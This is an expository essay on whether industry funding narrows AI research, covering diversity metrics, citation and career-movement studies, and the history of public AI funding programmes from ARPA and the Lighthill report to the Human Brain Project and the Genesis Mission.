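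A time limit can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose a monitoring tool would be worth 10 points and has a 60% chance of working within a year, while a full theory of neural networks would be worth 100 points and has a 20% chance of working within six years. On average, the tool is worth 6 points and the theory 20. With an 18-month limit, the tool is still worth 6 points, but the theory is worth nothing.

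Investors may not have imposed the limit. Anthropic had just gone public, but the team was choosing between kinds of safety research rather than weighing safety against a product. Even a researcher with no shares in the company could conclude that a theory that takes six years would come too late if dangerous systems might arrive within two or three. The team had also learned that the long project was harder than it had hoped, which is a good reason to drop a project whoever funds it. University researchers can keep working on the full explanation using open-weight models, but they can't examine the internals of Anthropic's models.

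## Does industry money measurably narrow research?

Several teams have counted large numbers of papers, citations and job moves to test whether AI research as a whole is becoming less varied, since stories about individual labs can't show this. They find that companies publish on a narrower range of topics than universities and attract a growing share of researchers. But none of these teams has shown that company money made the field narrower, and some of the best-known statistics are weaker evidence than they appear.

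### Measuring variety

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for narrowing, a fall in the variety of methods or questions that a field pursues. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a free archive for papers that journals have not yet reviewed. They picked out the AI papers by subject label and vocabulary, then used software to group words that often occur together into topics, such as one containing "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". After dropping topics made up of generic academic phrases, they had about 560 left.

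Counting topics isn't enough, because a field can have 500 topics and still put nearly all its papers into three of them. One of the measures they used, the Rao-Stirling index, considers both how evenly papers are spread and how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers, pᵢ and pⱼ, by the distance between them, dᵢⱼ, and adds up the results:

diversity = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

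The distance between two topics is small if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose language and vision are 0.2 apart, and logic is 0.8 from both.

| | Language | Vision | Logic | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.192 |
| Company | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.083 |

The university's score is (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.192. The company works on the same three topics but scores less than half that, because it does so little work on logic. Klinger and colleagues also used a measure that ignores distances and another, Weitzman's, that ignores shares and so would give the university and the company the same score.

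The Rao-Stirling index can fall even when researchers don't abandon any topic, because it depends on each topic's share of papers. If logic grows from 300 papers to 600 while the whole field grows from 1,000 to 6,000, logic's share drops from 30% to 10%. This matters for AI because 60% of the papers in the data appeared after 2018.

### Companies and universities compared

Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012, by the two measures that account for each topic's share of research. From 2017, some versions of their analysis showed signs of a decline, but most showed a levelling off. The rise came just as companies were moving into the field, which counts against the view that company money narrows research right away. The transformer also appeared in 2017, and its success may have drawn researchers away from more specialised methods, whoever was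 funding their work.

The comparison between companies and everyone else was clearer. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all posted after 2015, and the company papers were less varied on every version of every measure. Companies published relatively more on language, vision, online advertising, recommendation systems and getting the most out of GPUs, and relatively less on symbolic methods, health, and law and ethics. Surprisingly, self-driving cars were more of an academic topic. About 60% of the company papers also had a university author.

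The gap looks less certain when organisations are compared with each other. Klinger and colleagues analysed 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less varied in 15 of 18 regressions, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual level in only five. Half of the regressions included a separate term for each organisation, which normally makes it impossible to estimate the effect of being a company because organisations don't change type. Only two of the other nine gave a significant result.

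MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the organisations with the narrowest research, in the same group as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. The leading American universities also work with companies most often. They may have picked up companies' interests, or universities and companies may both have concentrated on what was working.

Companies could hardly have narrowed the field much through their own papers, because they didn't write enough of them. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. In the example, mixing 20% company papers with 80% university papers lowers diversity only from 0.192 to 0.178. To have a large effect, companies would have to change what other people work on. They might, since papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers.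 The gap was still roughly twofold after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and the number of institutions. But researchers may cite a company's paper only because they used its software.

### Who can afford to take part

Expensive research could also narrow the field by shutting people out. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a turning point, since few people had expected GPUs to improve neural networks so much. They then estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, hadn't taken off. They based these estimates on each group's record at conferences in areas that deep learning had barely affected, such as software engineering.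 If that record accurately predicts the group's AI papers before 2012, it can also be used to predict them for later years, and the difference between the predicted and actual numbers is the estimated effect of deep learning.

| Group | Extra papers a year per AI conference |
| --- | --- |
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
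| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

These are big changes. The firms averaged only 23 papers a year at each computer science conference.

This is one of the few studies designed to show cause and effect, but it measures who publishes, and a few rich institutions could still study many different things. Ahmed and Wahed blame unequal access to compute, partly because the large firms published more on deep learning than universities did. But deep learning also made private data and specialist staff more valuable, and using 2012 as the turning point can't separate their effects from that of compute. The method may also exaggerate the effect, because if software engineers moved into AI after 2012, they took papers away from the conferences used for the prediction.

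In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson report that about 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and nearly 70% in 2020. They also report that the share of leading-conference papers with an industry author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

Newer figures from Stanford's annual AI Index show a similar pattern. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) reports in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* that 70.7% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2022 and 20% to universities, whereas the shares were almost equal in 2011. Companies produced over 90% of 2025's notable models, according to United Nations University's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index mostly counts a model as notable if it set a record, attracted many citations or came into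 wide use. An expensive model is more likely to meet any of these criteria than a cheap one with an unusual design, so the figure shows who builds the leading systems but not how varied research is.

### Papers that thank a company

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten top AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding was 0.6% in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and charities funded about five times as many papers as companies did.

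Acknowledgements give only a lower bound on industry funding. Authors forget to mention funders, and a Google employee has little reason to list Google as one. This helps explain why companies appear in 11% of acknowledgements but 38% of author lists. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the period of heaviest spending. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the fall after 2020 came from companies publishing more on their own websites. If so, measured industry involvement can fall while companies' research becomes more important.

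Their most striking result is that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These percentages come from the h5-index, the largest number h such that h papers from the last five years have at least h citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers:

- industry-funded: 570 ÷ 4,801 = 12%
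- other funding: 893 ÷ 25,190 = 4%
- no funding: 380 ÷ 19,820 = 2%

Expressing the index as a percentage of papers favours small groups. Ten papers with 1 to 10 citations, one paper at each count, have an index of 5, or 50% of the papers. A hundred papers, ten at each count, have the same average number of citations, but their index is 10, or only 10% of the papers. There are five times as many papers with other funding as with industry funding, so part of the gap between 12% and 4% comes from the difference in group size.

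The medians are a better guide. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Companies may have picked projects that would have been cited anyway. Funding type also explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between papers, based on the square of the 0.133 correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas report. They give the share as 13.3% because they don't square the correlation.

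They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but their figures suggest only a slightly narrower outlook. The share of its citations that went to other industry-funded papers was about 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups, and the other two groups favoured their own kind even more. Industry-funded papers cited work that was, on average, about three months newer than the work cited by unfunded papers. Ten fields received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones.

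### Researchers who leave universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. Companies employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, reports that the earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while those of the top 1% at universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who permanently left universities wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents, but their chance of filing any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

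An older study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), seems to contradict this. It followed about 60,700 AI researchers worldwide and found that 89% had spent their whole observed careers outside industry, while 8% had moved into it. But it inferred employers from researchers' papers and included only people it could follow for at least five years, so someone who joined a company and stopped publishing would soon disappear from the data. The American job records don't have this problem, though they leave out other countries.

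Individual researchers have continued to leave universities for AI labs in 2026. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas. They point out that lab researchers can use models months ahead of the public, and that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day the median OpenAI researcher works. That is a strong attraction even for someone who doesn't care about pay. The article explains well why people go, but it is the testimony of two people who decided to stay and doesn't count how many have left.

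Many academics work in industry while keeping their university posts. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names three economists and a mathematician who are on leave from their universities. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues on such leave to stay in industry. These arrangements make papers harder to classify, since an author on leave may list the university, the company or both as their affiliation.

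Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar people whose papers were rejected. Because acceptance depends partly on luck, the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm in the next one to three years by 2–6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, as a result, the public gets about 1,000 fewer AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

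Losing a thousand papers would narrow public research only if those papers would have differed from the ones that remain. Deep learning specialists are especially likely to leave universities, so their departure could even make university research more varied, though smaller in volume and probably less influential.

### What companies study about safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, draws on 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, from a set of 9,439 on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Over time, the companies concentrated more on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and less on problems that show up in use, such as bias. The researchers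 also found little work on misinformation, addictive features, copyright, or the use of AI in medicine and finance.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, which is that companies have unreleased models and outsiders usually don't, so it makes sense for companies to do the research that requires them. But companies also have the best records of how people use their products. Research on addictive features or copyright could help regulators and people suing the company, so its managers have a reason to avoid such topics, or at least not to publish on them. Counting papers can't distinguish a subject that nobody in a company studies from one that staff study privately.

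In one well-known case, a company objected to a topic. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job there after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including biased training data and environmental impact. Jurowetzki and colleagues call this a dismissal, while Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. The paper was still published in 2021.

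Outside researchers often have links to the companies too. Gnewuch and Ruas cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. A tie, such as a grant or a past job, doesn't show that the company influenced what the author wrote.

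### What academics got from companies

Universities produced the first popular software for deep learning, Theano and Caffe. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, both free, replaced them. Jurowetzki and colleagues, who worry about private control of research, say these tools dramatically lowered the barriers to entry. A student can describe a network in a few lines of code, and the software calculates the corrections to the weights. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers more often mentioned code and the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests that companies were more willing to release their programs. The psychologists who built Centaur, the model of human choices, depended on Meta's open weights.

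The benefits reach well beyond computer science. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that cheap AI tools can give researchers at poorer institutions the kind of help with programming and statistics that only elite laboratories used to have. They add that most of these tools work best in English and that many run on companies' private models.

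Free tools can help researchers and also narrow research. If PyTorch cuts the time to build a neural network from a month to a day, and a rival method still takes a month, many more people can do AI research, but a smaller share will choose the rival method. A measure based on shares would show a loss of variety, even if every researcher were better off.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

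Company research would look narrow whether companies funded approaches that already worked, hired people who were already pursuing them, or redirected people who would otherwise have studied something else. Money would have changed what researchers studied only in the last case.

The evidence for selective hiring is fairly good. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that in any given year, an academic who published on deep learning was about 76% more likely than others to move to industry. The figure fell to 19% after they controlled for citations, output and professional connections. Companies therefore favored deep learning specialists, but even more clearly favored prominent researchers.

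To detect redirection, researchers would have to compare how people's topics change after a move with how they change for similar people who stayed. Suppose deep learning makes up 60% of a researcher's papers before she joins a company and 90% afterwards. If the share also rises from 60% to 80% for a matched colleague who stays at the university, the move accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. Jurowetzki and colleagues used this kind of comparison for citations. People who moved gained about 5 percentile places on their matched colleagues, then lost the advantage over about ten years. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggested the same comparison for topics as future work.

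Researchers could also compare the topics of accepted and rejected authors in Miserocchi and colleagues' study, since luck partly decided which of them companies noticed. But having a paper accepted might itself encourage someone to stay with the same topic, so companies might not account for all of the difference between the groups. A company grant competition would allow a cleaner comparison between applicants who only just won and those who only just lost. Any later difference in their topics would probably come from the grant.

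None of these studies has used such a design to measure changes in topic. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that someone needs to test whether companies really shape the field. The available evidence of redirection comes from single cases. 爱范儿, relaying a Financial Times report, says that within a year Google reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors, who had built its program for predicting protein structures. Some went to genomics or nuclear fusion, and others to research assistants built on Gemini. Google replied that its science teams had widened their work rather than changed direction. The work may have done both, since the researchers now cover more subjects but rely more on a single model.

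Even a good comparison of movers and stayers could miss much of the effect. If students choose deep learning because companies hire for it, and professors choose it because companies supply the software, companies also influence the research of people who stay in universities. The comparison would find little difference between the two groups, however much companies had influenced both. Ahmed and Wahed's method could in principle detect a shift across the whole field, if someone used it to track the variety of topics rather than the number of papers. But companies moved into AI because deep learning had started to work, so it would be very hard to separate the effect of their money from the effect of deep learning's success.

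## What did earlier public programmes do to the field?

Governments paid for most AI research before companies did. Their early programmes are finished, so we can compare officials' aims with the effects on the field. Some helped make one method dominant, and two short reviews nearly ended whole lines of work. The biggest programmes mostly missed their goals but left behind trained people and useful tools.

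### A few favoured laboratories

AI began on small grants. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), funding grew in 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), opened an office for computing. A project at MIT on sharing one computer among many users spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

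ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the agency chose well-connected groups without formal competition and didn't require particular results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of the ARPA office that funded this work, had taught at MIT and later went back there. He hoped AI would help officers command forces, but researchers could work on almost anything, and they produced early programs for planning and vision.

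The favoured laboratories preferred symbolic AI to neural networks. The US Navy had paid for the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, but students learned little about such work. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, all by authors with degrees from MIT or Stanford. He reports that the main textbooks covered only symbolic methods and that one from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

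This looks like lock-in, but neural networks also had a serious technical problem. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't even learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. More layers solve the problem, but nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train them. ARPA's money probably widened a lead that symbolic AI already had.

### The ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s, US defence and intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In 1964 they asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), for advice. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) says an agency might fund such work because it is intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency, or because it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies' motive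 had been mainly practical, so it studied whether they needed machine translation.

The ALPAC committee concluded that government agencies didn't need machine translation. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the government had no vacant posts for translators, and that one agency had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 a month. People also took about twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. If a human translation costs $40 more than a machine translation but saves each reader $2 worth of time, it is cheaper overall once more than 20 people read it. The committee estimated the same threshold for real documents.

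Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but criticises the report. The committee compared general systems, some of them prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a restricted set of sentences. It considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian. It also put past spending at $20 million, when US research on machine translation had probably received $12–13 million.

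The committee's chairman, John Pierce, still wanted $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. The National Academy of Sciences had asked him to state this explicitly because it feared that readers of the report would cut that research too. But substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. A few projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. Peter Toma, who had worked on a government-funded project at Georgetown University, developed the translation system Systran, which the US Air Force and the European Commission later used.

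### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent view of the field. According to Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), he worked on it for 39 days and charged £491.40.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) sorted AI into three categories. Category A was automation for practical purposes, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and mind. Lighthill thought both had made respectable, if disappointing, progress. He saw little reason to fund category B, which he called "building robots". It was supposed to connect the other two, and included general work on language, vision and common-sense problem solving.

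Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program can choose between 10 actions at each step, it has 100,000 possible plans of five steps and 10 billion of ten steps. A computer 1,000 times faster could look only three steps further ahead. Programs therefore needed detailed human knowledge of each problem, which undermined the hope of a general method.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974) that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also objected that the three categories left out AI's main scientific aim of understanding problem solving itself, whether by a brain or a machine. But he admitted that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he called AI research so far "only moderately successful".

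Lighthill's report was less independent than it appeared. Agar shows that the research council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. Haigh goes further and says the council wanted the report to give it grounds to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, though research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh by prompting a reorganisation. He had some sympathy for neural networks, since he put models of them in category C. Geoffrey Hinton, a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report came out, later did more than almost anyone to revive neural networks.

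### Why cuts spread so far, and where they didn't

These reviews mattered so much because researchers depended on few funders. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of dropping a subject in a bad year. A field with one funder then has a 30% chance of losing all its money, while a field with five funders who decide independently has a chance of about 0.2%. But funders read the same reports, so they may withdraw together, which would bring the second figure closer to the first.

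People call such collapses in funding and interest "AI winters", and many histories date the first to 1974–1980. The causes they give include the Lighthill report and Congress's decision during the Vietnam War to restrict ARPA to research with a direct military use. Haigh disputes that there was a general winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Cuts at a few famous laboratories hurt the people most likely to write memoirs, while AI spread to many other universities. But membership doesn't measure funding, so the field may have grown while its most expensive projects suffered.

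### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. Japanese companies had mostly followed American designs, and the ministry wanted them to lead. It also wanted to answer the charge that Japan used foreign research without contributing its own. The name placed the planned computers after four earlier generations, which had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

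The project committed to logic programming, in which programmers write down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. A program might contain the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carla's, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Carla's grandparent, the computer works backwards through the rule and finds Ann. Thousands of rules create many possible routes to a proof, so the designers wanted many processors to search at once. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion steps of logical inference a second, when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000.

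The project bet on both parallel processors and logic programming, which fitted together badly. To keep the processors coordinated, it used languages in which a program commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. If that rule leads nowhere, the program can't go back and try another, so it may miss an answer that follows from the facts. These languages therefore lacked much of what had made logic attractive.

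Ordinary computers also improved too quickly for special machines to stay ahead. If standard machines double in speed every two years, a special machine designed to be ten times faster than current ones loses its lead less than seven years after design begins. The project built five working parallel machines, along with software for legal reasoning and for proving theorems, but found hardly any commercial market. It trained a generation of Japanese researchers and contributed a lot to the study of programming languages for parallel computers.

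### The answers in America and Britain

Other governments reacted long before they could know whether Japan's approach worked.

| Programme | Years | Total budget | Main aims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1994 | ¥57 billion (about $320 million) | Parallel computers for logic programming |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Military machines that could see, understand speech and reason |
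| Alvey Programme (UK) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, including about £150 million from industry | Chips, software engineering, expert systems and better interfaces |

The United States spent about three times as much as the Japanese project it feared. Japan's annual spending on the project was less than 1% of its electronics and communications industry's spending on research and development.

In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum campaigned for a national programme. He was a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, and had co-founded companies in the field. He warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. Haigh calls the campaign hugely successful.

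There was some evidence that expert systems worked. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts a customer's order needed, and said that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But success at configuring computers was little evidence that a vehicle could drive itself across open country. Haigh writes that Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems were ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes the intended result as a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human.

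By 1985, DARPA was supporting 92 projects at 60 institutions. It planned to combine their results in military systems, but the parts were hard to fit together. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, cut AI funding sharply, and the agency abandoned its main self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Speech recognition did better, as did a logistics planner called DART, which the US military introduced in 1991. DARPA later said that DART's savings had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI, although as the funder it had an interest in making that claim.

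British officials also changed their minds. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended more support for AI, including a significant upgrade of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Companies had started to use expert systems by then, so he had new evidence to consider as well as new competition from Japan. The timing still suggests that Japan mattered more to ministers, who had turned down an invitation to join its project and then set up Alvey in response. Alvey got companies and universities to work together, but it didn't rescue Britain's computer industry, and the government never paid for a full second phase.

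The boom ended in what Haigh considers the real AI winter. At the 1984 conference of the American AI association, Drew McDermott of Yale had described a worst case in which the military programme collapsed, Japan gave up and every start-up failed. Much of this had come true by the end of the decade. Companies found expert systems expensive to maintain, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI then became more pluralistic as people lost faith in the dominant approaches.

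### The Human Brain Project

Europe's largest attempt to copy the brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small piece of rat brain in detail. In a 2009 talk, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He and his colleagues then proposed the Human Brain Project, which would combine what neuroscientists knew in one simulation, help doctors understand brain diseases and inspire new kinds of computer.

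In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene as the winners of its "flagship" competition. Each project would get up to €1 billion over ten years from the European Union, member states and other partners. The competition favoured ambitious proposals, so a team that promised better brain atlases for €50 million would have had little chance, even if it was much more likely to succeed.

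Many neuroscientists thought a whole-brain simulation was premature. A detailed model needs the strength of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, and researchers had measured very few of these. With millions of unknown values, a modeller can often find a combination that reproduces the available recordings, but the model may still be wrong about everything else. In 2015 Markram's Blue Brain team, which had separate Swiss funding, published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has almost three million times as many.

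The dispute became public on 7 July 2014, when more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter that eventually gathered over 800 signatures. The project's leaders had just dropped a group of laboratories studying cognition from the core plan for the next stage. The signatories objected to the narrower scope and to how the leaders made decisions and distributed money. They asked for an independent review and threatened not to apply for the project's partner funding if the Commission ignored them.

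Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, led a mediation whose March 2015 report largely supported the critics. The report recommended bringing back cognitive research, concentrating on tools that other scientists could use, and separating the people who managed the money from those who received it. The project's board had already voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that Markram led. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016.

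From then on, the project mainly built shared infrastructure for neuroscience. It ended in September 2023 after spending €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. It never simulated a human brain, but it produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and EBRAINS, an online service where researchers share data and run models. Researchers also built simplified models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, and French hospitals began a trial to see whether these could help surgeons decide where to operate. The project also supported two brain-inspired computers, in Manchester and Heidelberg.

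Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the project was good value. The atlas and data service might never have existed if laboratories had received the same money in small grants. But the Commission could have funded them directly in 2013, without first spending two years on a plan that much of the field rejected. The critics changed the project's direction, while the British researchers whom Lighthill criticised had no such success. This may be partly because the Commission needed hundreds of neuroscientists to take part.

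### Small sums for neural networks

Hinton struggled to find a permanent post in Britain and went to the United States. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published an influential paper demonstrating backpropagation, a way to calculate how to adjust each weight in a network with many layers. A private foundation and the US Navy's research office funded the work. Hinton disliked depending on military money, and in 1987 he moved to Toronto with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that gets much of its income from governments.

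Interest in neural networks faded again in the 1990s because other ways of learning from data often worked better on the small datasets of the time. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund Hinton's proposed programme on neural computation and perception. It cost roughly half a million Canadian dollars a year, which paid for regular meetings and gave members more time for research. Members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton.

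In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method that trained a deep network one layer at a time, which persuaded more people that deep networks could work. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet without using that method, so CIFAR's main contribution was probably to keep people working on neural networks until GPUs and large collections of labelled images were available.

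CIFAR's programme had cost about C$4 million by 2012, and the Human Brain Project cost roughly 200 times as much. The CIFAR figure understates the full cost of the work, because universities and research councils paid for most of the members' salaries, students and equipment. The programme is also famous because it succeeded, while unsuccessful programmes of the same size are easily forgotten. Europe could have funded about 200 such programmes instead, but nobody knows whether one in ten or one in a thousand would have had a comparable effect.

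### Do states pick badly?

The record partly supports the idea that officials are bad at choosing methods. Japan chose a computer design years before anyone could know whether customers would want it. Strategic Computing promised particular machines by particular dates, and the Human Brain Project promised a simulation without having most of the measurements it needed. These commitments made it embarrassing to change course. CIFAR funded people to pursue a question and could easily renew or stop the programme.

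But officials rarely chose alone. Feigenbaum, Markram and Lighthill were all distinguished scientists, and governments had no easy way to tell which experts to believe. Companies misjudged the field too. IBM helped launch AI, but around 1960 an internal report argued against broad support for it. Private investors later lost money on expert systems and on computers built to run LISP.

Judging public programmes only by their stated goals is also misleading. The National Research Council points out that federal money financed most of America's early digital computers. The internet grew out of a DARPA network, and public funding helped turn relational databases, which store information in linked tables, into a multibillion-dollar industry, according to the National Academies. Some of ARPA's best results came from the same loose arrangements with favoured laboratories that had helped push neural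 networks out of textbooks.

These benefits don't prove that the programmes were well chosen. Anyone who spends $1 billion on research will train people and produce some useful software. The fair comparison is with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and nobody can observe that. A programme that left $600 million worth of tools and skills was still a poor choice if spending the same money on smaller grants would have left $900 million worth.

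Public programmes that favoured other methods also funded some work on neural networks. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme funded Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer the van by imitating a human driver. DARPA had planned its driving research around hand-written programs for vision and reasoning, but it had funded enough different groups that one could try something else.

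## What are governments paying for now, and can they change the direction?

Governments now spend most of their AI money on applying neural networks or on the chips that run them, and little on other methods. Official totals are hard to compare because they mix committed money with budget requests that a parliament may refuse and investment that officials hope to attract from companies.

### American science money

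President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the output of American research by giving scientists AI models, data and supercomputers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) described commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. It didn't break down the total, and the agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as grants, so the amount of new money is unknown.

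The sums that outsiders can trace are much smaller. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, announced over $320 million of investments in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 it offered research teams another $293 million, according to *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding* (2026). E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that the department had picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications by July. If the $293 million covers all of them, the average project will get about $1 million. But the department's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), says that selecting a project doesn't commit the department to fund it.

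The US Department of Energy's AI budget was $889 million in fiscal 2026, and the department has requested $1.97 billion for 2027 (*Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). Of that, $1.2 billion would go to a new office for AI and quantum computing, partly for supercomputers. Without that office, AI spending would fall to $769 million. The House spending bill includes no money for the office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The bill also rejects most of a proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research. Legislators have told the department to use Genesis money only for the purposes Congress approved (FASEB's *Washington Update*).

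Genesis mostly extends the mainstream method to new subjects. The teams get AI models from industry partners and apply them to problems such as designing chips and running nuclear plants. The department also funds one alternative, neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells, but only as part of a $1.1 billion programme that also runs its supercomputers.

### American defence money

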